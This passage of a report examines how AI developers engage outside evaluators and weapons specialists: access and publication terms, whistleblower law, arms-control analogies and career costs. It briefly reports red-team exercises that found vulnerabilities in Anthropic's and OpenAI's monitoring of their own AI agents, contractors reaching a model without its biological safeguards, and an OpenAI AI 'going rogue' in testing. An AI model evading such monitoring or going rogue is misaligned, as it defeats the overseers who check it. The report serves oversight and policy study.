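The second change was to the terms of publication. METR had worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it didn't, and it removed nothing. A veto would also have been conspicuous, because METR had permission to say throughout that it was doing a review. METR still wanted future agreements to let the company remove only sensitive details, and the October terms did that.

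### Who reviews the biology

METR's reviews are of limited use for judging weapons risks. METR said it lacked expertise in fields such as biological weapons and hacking, and it did not review the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons.

SecureBio has that expertise. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, it published a pilot review of the February report before starting on the August chapter. A reviewer who checks every argument in such a chapter can still miss a gap like the one on the contractor platforms, unless they also ask where the safeguards are not running.

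SecureBio has published the rules it follows when it assesses a model, which build on a standard it developed with other evaluators. It sometimes charges companies for the cost of the work and sometimes takes no money, and it discloses which. It never accepts funding that depends on the result. It asks for versions of the model without safeguards, and if it thinks its access was inadequate, it says so in its public report.

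Some of the rules guard against companies training models to pass the test. SecureBio keeps one set of questions that it shares with nobody, and regularly compares a model's scores on that set with its scores on the rest. It gives companies only summary results, so they can't work on individual questions.

SecureBio's rules also let developers ask it to remove confidential business information but not unfavourable results. However, under Anthropic's October terms, SecureBio needed the company's approval to publish, and a company that can withhold a whole report still has most of the control. As with METR's pilot, the best protection is probably that everyone knows the review is happening.

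### Embedded evaluators

The speed of embedded evaluators is of limited use to the public if the company controls what they publish. In September 2026, Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence".

According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the negotiations said that as recently as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October Anthropic's position had apparently softened. Anthropic said the claim didn't accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports, and that it removes confidential information but lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

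The companies fear that evaluators will carry their secrets to competitors, and the fear has some basis. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models and later probed its public-facing systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

The proposed remedies would also have drawbacks. One proposal was to have company employees observe the evaluators at work, which would make a biologist with doubts less likely to confide in the evaluators. Another was to bar evaluators from working at two developers at the same time, which would reduce the advantage outsiders gain from seeing several companies' models.

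Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access on 15 October. Six METR employees got company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic staff can share information with them as they would with a colleague working on the same risks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The METR employees cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set beforehand, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information.

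| Anthropic's tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator named in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can dispute publicly | None |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

In October, the evaluator with the best access was one that says it lacks expertise in biological weapons and hacking, while the biosecurity specialists had the least access and the weakest publication rights. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access after the August review. By 30 November, Johnson reported that METR, SecureBio and Accenture all had "employee-like access". Either Anthropic had expanded SecureBio's access within six weeks or the article simplified the arrangement.

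Anthropic says that evaluators should be financially independent of the company they assess. METR comes close to this. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it takes no payment for such work, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free access to models. Donors promised it around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need any developer's money. The independence of Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture, is less clear. Anthropic named it in September as its first embedded evaluator, and a consultancy may have commercial reasons to stay on good terms with a large AI company.

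Even an evaluator that takes no money can lose its access, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who examines them. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". In September, more than 200 researchers signed a letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

METR and Redwood Research have described how this pressure affected them. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack but spent six days over three visits, and they received more complete records only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions.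 But they also said they had worried about deterring companies from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident, and that this had shaped some of their drafting and redaction decisions. A biologist employed by a developer worries about her job in much the same way, and removing the company's veto wouldn't remove either worry.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that big banks get whole teams of examiners. He is probably right that there is too much material for six people. The comparison also fails because a bank can't pick its regulator.

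A few people can still find a lot if their task is narrow. In early 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported that one of its staff and one from Redwood had done the same at OpenAI, with similar results. Security staff at both companies had presumably tested these systems already. The exercises are the best evidence so far that outsiders with brief inside access can catch things that employees miss, though they concerned monitoring and not weapons.

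### What the law protects

Evaluators depend on being shown the right things or told where to look. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had obtained a key to models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers. The access had been open for several weeks, and Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of learning about it.

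California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and gives some legal protection to employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. That includes most members of an in-house biosecurity or cyber team. A developer can't punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for these reports, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and pass what they learn to their directors at least every quarter.

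This law would help a virologist whose manager hid the results of an alarming trial, but it would do little for one who thinks a colleague's rating of 2 should have been a 3, because a generous interpretation of ambiguous evidence is hard to present as a specific and substantial danger. Yet employment is most likely to affect findings through small differences like this one.

The protection is for employees, so it probably doesn't extend to METR's staff working at Anthropic. The European Union's whistleblower rules also cover people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers, and the EU's AI Act applies those rules to reports of breaches of the act.

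Audit duties are weaker. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to disclose how much outside evaluators helped assess a new model, but it doesn't require them to use any. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which Meta declined to sign, calls for independent evaluators to test developers' riskiest models, with exceptions. New York's RAISE Act will add duties similar to California's in 2027. In September 2026, President Trump and leading AI executives signed a one-page accord that included independent evaluation among its four measures but didn't specify how evaluators should do the work.

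### Private arms control

Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, argues that AI companies are building their own arms-control system that answers to no outside institution. He compares the weapons specialists at Anthropic and OpenAI to the verification officers of international bodies. Those officers work under treaties and answer to governments, whereas a company can overrule or dismiss its specialists.

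Sofi contrasts the companies with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has 193 member states. In March 2026 the OPCW published a report on how AI affects the chemical weapons treaty, and it wants to work with developers. But it cannot require companies to submit their tests for review or to consult it before releasing a model.

He also doubts that the companies' own arrangements will last. His best evidence is that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, reasoning that restraint achieves little if competitors don't match it. That reasoning applies equally to separate reporting lines, generous access for evaluators and large biology teams, which all take money and time, so competition could weaken these too.

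His claim that governments have no specialists of comparable technical depth to those at the companies is too strong. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, and its American counterpart tested the biology skills of Claude Opus 4.6. Governments mainly lack the right to require such tests. The comparison with treaty inspectors is also loose. Anthropic's chemists examine their own employer's product, so they are more like a drug company's toxicologists, whose results the company must give to a regulator.

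Sofi's main remedy would create that missing obligation by requiring every developer to submit its evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to an outside body with the expertise to assess them. Submitting them privately would avoid publishing a guide to a model's most dangerous abilities, and would let the outside body see results that a company chose not to mention.

It is less clear who would receive the results. The OPCW has expertise in chemistry, but developers have concentrated most of their testing in biology, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. National institutes are the more practical choice. They would need legal authority over companies that now cooperate voluntarily, and enough chemists and virologists to assess the results. They would have to compete with those same companies to hire these specialists.

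## What joining costs scientists and security researchers

Specialists considering a job at an AI developer also have to consider how it will affect their later careers. Joining can mean fewer publications, less laboratory practice or the loss of a security clearance, and it limits what they can say in public. The evidence for these effects is mostly anecdotal. Nearly everyone who has described working at a developer, or leaving one, worked on AI rather than on pathogens or weapons, and most were at Anthropic or OpenAI. For virologists and weapons chemists, the best guide to these effects is how careers in their fields normally work.

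### Papers and laboratory work

University virologists win grants and permanent posts largely on their published papers. Some of what they learn at an AI developer is too dangerous to publish, and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic, for example, kept the details of its 2023 biology project secret. Few journals would accept a paper without methods or scores, so such work adds little to a scientist's publication record.

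Anthropic publishes some of its biology work, including the Frontier Red Team's account of its uplift trials. Officials and journalists probably read these articles more than virology journals, but university hiring committees usually give more weight to peer-reviewed papers.

Machine-learning staff lose less of their ability to publish than biologists do. The researchers who built Anthropic's constitutional classifiers could publish the method and its error rates, because neither would help anyone make a weapon. Biologists write the detailed rules on what to block, which the company is least able to publish.

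Suppose a virologist who normally publishes three papers a year spends three years at a developer and publishes one in total. She returns to the job market eight papers behind a rival who stayed. She also hasn't handled a live virus in that time, because a job testing AI models is unlikely to come with the approval and laboratory needed to work with dangerous pathogens.

The company loses too, because part of a virologist's value is knowing where experiments go wrong, and that knowledge goes out of date. A part-time university post would help both sides, but the virologist job Google DeepMind advertised in 2026 was full-time.

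### Credit for finding flaws

Security researchers build their reputations on the flaws they report, which they can usually publish once the program's owner has fixed them. They can therefore keep more of a public record at a developer than a virologist can. Anthropic's red team research site, for example, includes a June 2025 study in which models without special hacking training used a new set of tools to attack networks of dozens of computers. A researcher whose record lapses can also rebuild it by entering competitions.

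Scientists and security researchers who join a developer have to keep some findings private, especially ways around their employer's safeguards. When a model finds a flaw, the person who ran it may struggle to show how much their own skill contributed.

Some security professionals object to how much the companies publish. flyingpenguin's *Anthropic AI Safety Lead Can’t Hack It*, a hostile blog post about a researcher who left in February 2026, argued that publishing red-team methods gives attackers a map of the defences. It claimed that machine-learning researchers publish by instinct, while security professionals share information only with those who need it. This exaggerates the difference, since security researchers have long published their methods so that others can find the weaknesses. But it suggests that a security researcher at an AI company could lose some colleagues' respect for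 publishing and others' for keeping quiet.

### Clearances and official trust

A weapons specialist's career depends more on official trust than on papers. In the United States, people lose access to secret material when they leave the job that required that access. They can usually regain it fairly easily within about two years, after which they normally need a new investigation. This limit probably explains why Anthropic's advertisement for a cyber policy lead was open to people who had held a clearance in the past two years. A chemist from a defence laboratory could therefore regain access much more easily after 18 months at a developer than after three years, unless the new job also required a clearance.

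Official trust may also depend on the employer's relations with the government. Axios reported that Anthropic broke with the Defense Department early in 2026 over the possible use of its technology for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The research centre CSET lists a BBC report on the dispute from 24 February, *US threatens Anthropic with deadline in dispute on AI safeguards*. Anthropic was advertising its chemical-weapons job at the time, so an applicant from the military would have been joining a company in open conflict with a former employer they might work for again.

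No public evidence shows that anyone lost a clearance or a job offer because of the government's dispute with Anthropic. The government kept working with the company on other matters, including who could use Claude Mythos 5.1.

*AI companies are hiring chemical weapons experts for safety*, a commentary in Silicon Canals, criticised the companies for recruiting these experts while their products were embedded in military systems. Silicon Canals is a minor outlet, but former treaty inspectors and other specialists from arms-control bodies could easily share its concern.

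### Promises not to criticise

OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign both a confidentiality agreement and a non-disparagement agreement, which bans criticism of the company even if it reveals no secrets. In May 2024 Vox reported that the ban lasted for life and that even admitting the agreement existed would break it (quoted in Willison, 2024). People who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which was often worth millions of dollars.

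OpenAI backed down within about a week. It released most former employees from their non-disparagement agreements and promised not to cancel anyone's vested shares, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It also removed the non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. Quartz reported that it kept agreements in which the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. Sam Altman apologised and said he hadn't known about the threat to people's shares. Leaked documents suggested that he and other senior executives had signed papers containing it, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*.

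Anthropic had a milder version. McCandlish, a cofounder, wrote that the company had never tied such agreements to vested equity, but had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. Anthropic began removing them on 1 June 2024 and let people who had signed them say so. McCandlish seemed to suggest that earlier agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention them. A former employee replied that his agreement had explicitly forbidden this.

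Nanda writes in *Neel Nanda's Shortform* that when he left Anthropic in mid-2022, after six months, he accepted a cash payment in return for signing an agreement that limited what he could say. He later concluded that he had "undervalued my ability to speak freely", and Anthropic released him when he asked. He hadn't worked on misuse, but a biologist who accepted severance then would probably have received similar terms.

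Former employees still have a duty of confidentiality after a developer drops its non-disparagement clauses. A biologist who resigns over a trial can now call her former employer careless, but she usually can't publish the results that convinced her, and she probably wouldn't want to if they are hazardous. Even if her evidence is good, her criticism can therefore sound as vague as that of someone who has none.

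When current and former AI company staff published an open letter in 2024, Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* warned that readers hoping for shocking allegations would be disappointed. One organiser, Daniel Kokotajlo, made only one specific complaint in the accompanying news coverage, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the signatories had nothing worse to report or were unable to report it.

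### Standing as an independent expert

Doubts about non-disparagement agreements persisted after people moved to new jobs. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post from the 2024 dispute, listed former OpenAI staff who might still be bound by them. Its compilers removed Geoffrey Irving, then research director of Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), and Chris Painter, METR's head of policy, after both reported never signing one. Beth Barnes, METR's head of research, reported that OpenAI had recently released her from hers.

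Irving and Painter had made no promises, but they still had to say so. Barnes's case was more serious because METR assesses AI developers. If she had stayed under the agreement, readers might have mistaken her silence about OpenAI for approval, and she couldn't have corrected them.

Scientists who join a developer also face formal conflict-of-interest rules. Many experts on US federal advisory committees count as temporary government employees, and ethics law bars them from matters affecting their employer's finances unless the agency grants a waiver. Agencies can instead appoint someone as an industry representative. A developer's virologist could therefore still speak on a panel about AI and biology, but perhaps only on behalf of industry.

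Joining an AI developer is probably less of a problem for scientists who review grants. Reviewers generally have to step aside when their own employer is involved, but AI companies seldom compete for virology grants. It is unknown whether any panel has turned away a developer's biologist.

Shares can make a return to public service expensive. An employee with unsold shares would face the same choice as Ian Hogarth, who sold his Anthropic stake after joining Britain's institute.

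People have moved from AI companies to public posts, at least in AI research and policy, including several leaders of the AI Security Institute. There is no comparable record of staff virologists returning to universities or weapons chemists to defence laboratories, though few of them have held company jobs long enough to leave.

### How people received the weapons jobs

The job advertisements for chemical-weapons experts became widely known in March 2026, but Konrad (2026), in *Why Are Two Of The Biggest AI Startups Hiring Chemical Weapons Experts?*, had already called them "potentially troubling" on 21 January. He accepted that the jobs were meant to stop models from helping people make dirty bombs, but wondered whether the danger had grown. He also noted that AI companies already employed former government agents and counter-terrorism specialists, and that Google DeepMind had advertised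 for a biosecurity scientist more than a year before.

In March, some people on X thought Anthropic's advertisement was a joke, and others were reminded of Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films, according to Creative Collaboration's *Anthropic is looking for a weapons and explosives expert* (2026). Anthropic told the BBC that the job resembled others it had already created in sensitive areas, according to the copy of the report on MyJoyOnline.

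The BBC also reported the more serious criticism. The technology researcher Stephanie Hare asked whether it was "ever safe" to let AI systems handle sensitive information about chemicals and explosives. She said no international treaty covered this kind of work, according to Briefly's *AI firm Anthropic seeks weapons expert to stop users from 'misuse'*. Other experts feared that the approach would give AI tools information about weapons, even if the tools were told not to use it, according to a summary posted by SCSC, a British club for safety engineers.

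That fear is only partly justified. A specialist can decide what a model should refuse without teaching it anything, and models already learn a lot about chemistry from ordinary text. But the specialist's test questions and examples of dangerous answers would gather sensitive material in one place, where someone could steal it. Hare's point about oversight is stronger, since no outside body checks how a company stores such material.

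These critics were mostly commentators and journalists. Nobody appears to have asked weapons chemists what they think of colleagues who take such jobs, so it's unclear whether the coverage harmed anyone's professional standing. Mockery on social media probably matters less to a chemist's career than the opinion of a former supervisor who is asked for a reference.

Anyone who joined Anthropic's biology team in the summer of 2026 was joining a company that had just blocked biologists elsewhere from using Claude Fable 5 for their work. Security researchers faced similar restrictions. One biologist attacked the biology restrictions in an anonymous guest post on Cremieux's newsletter. The biologist's reasons for staying anonymous are unknown, but taking sides in public may feel risky even to people who don't work for a developer.

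This could make some specialists reluctant to put an AI company on their CV. It could attract others who think the rules are bad and want to improve them.

### People who left

Mrinank Sharma joined Anthropic in August 2023 after a doctorate in machine learning and led its safeguards research team. In February 2026 he resigned with a public letter warning that "the world is in peril" from AI, bioweapons and other dangers. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning 'world is in peril'* (2026) quoted him on constant pressure "to set aside what matters most". But according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*, he also wrote that he felt lucky to have contributed, and listed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism that he had helped put into use.

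David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October 2026 and explained why in The Atlantic (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working but thought the company was launching products too quickly to take enough care, and he cited its failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, where layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its testing systems and working more with outside testers.

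Robinson's essay is also some evidence that the 2024 changes worked, because the old terms would have forbidden it. Neither he nor Sharma trained as a biologist or a hacker, so their accounts show what safety staff object to at these companies but not what domain experts lose by joining.

According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, Anthropic's staff must stay six months before any shares vest, and Coxon resigned after four. He worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, so his resignation shows little about misuse testing.

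OpenAI's head of preparedness role has the most visible turnover: three people have held it, none for a full year. Altman warned applicants in December 2025 that it would be "a stressful job" (Johnivan, 2025, *Sam Altman*).

All three stayed at OpenAI, though. Aleksander Madry's next role still involved some safety work, according to Fortune (2025), and Obsolete reported that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela was pleased to be building things again after 11 years without contributing code. So the job doesn't appear to have damaged their careers inside the company. But they were AI researchers and product managers, so they had plenty of other work open to them there, more than a weapons chemist would have.

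Others who oversaw the testing have left OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had chaired the group that advises on releases. Their exits alone don't show that they regretted the work. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), some employees saw the company's repeated reshuffles as a sign of instability. Reshuffles are hard on the specialists who remain, because each new manager has to learn why a biologist's warnings deserve attention.

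### What they gain

Researchers who join can gain a lot, including direct influence over model releases. The red-team members whose doubts delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025 did their first analysis in a hotel room, according to Hvylya's *A Bioweapons Scare in a Hotel Room*. A university virologist might write an excellent paper on the same danger and wait years for anyone to act on it. Staff also get early access to models, engineers to build their tests and, usually, higher pay than in public-sector jobs.

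Some people enjoy the work. Heaton called it the "best and weirdest job" he had ever had, praised his colleagues, and described a London schedule of one or two office days a week that suited him as a father of two. He was recruiting at the time, so he had an incentive to leave out the drawbacks.

Accounts from people who refused such jobs are rarer. Josh Engels, who chose METR over Anthropic and OpenAI, was an AI researcher, not a biologist. Any biologists who refused for the sake of their publications probably didn't say so publicly.

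### Who still applies

These drawbacks are greatest for people who want to return to their previous careers. Suppose a country has 100 qualified virologists. Forty are young and need papers to get a permanent post, 40 run their own laboratories, and 20 have left laboratory work or are close to retirement. If 5% of the first two groups and 30% of the last would apply to a developer, it gets 10 applicants, six of them from the last group. The applicants may be excellent, but on average they'll have less recent laboratory experience than the virologists who didn't apply.

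Self-selection already narrows the range of views on a team, and these drawbacks probably narrow it further, because scientists whose influence depends on their independence, including many critics of the companies, have the most to lose by joining. Nobody has published data on who applies, but companies could learn more by asking the candidates who turned them down.

The career setbacks that deter people from joining also make it harder for those who join to leave. A security researcher who disagrees with a release decision can probably find another job within weeks. A chemist whose clearance has lapsed, or a virologist with a three-year gap in her publications, has more reason to stay and avoid conflict. These specialists are the hardest for the companies to replace, but they may feel least able to threaten to resign.

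Shorter stays would do less harm to specialists' careers. A university could grant a virologist two years' leave and keep her post open, and a chemist could return to government before needing a new background investigation. But the developer would lose each specialist soon after she had learned how its models behave. Paid laboratory time, or permission to publish findings after a delay, would also reduce the harm without shortening anyone's stay.
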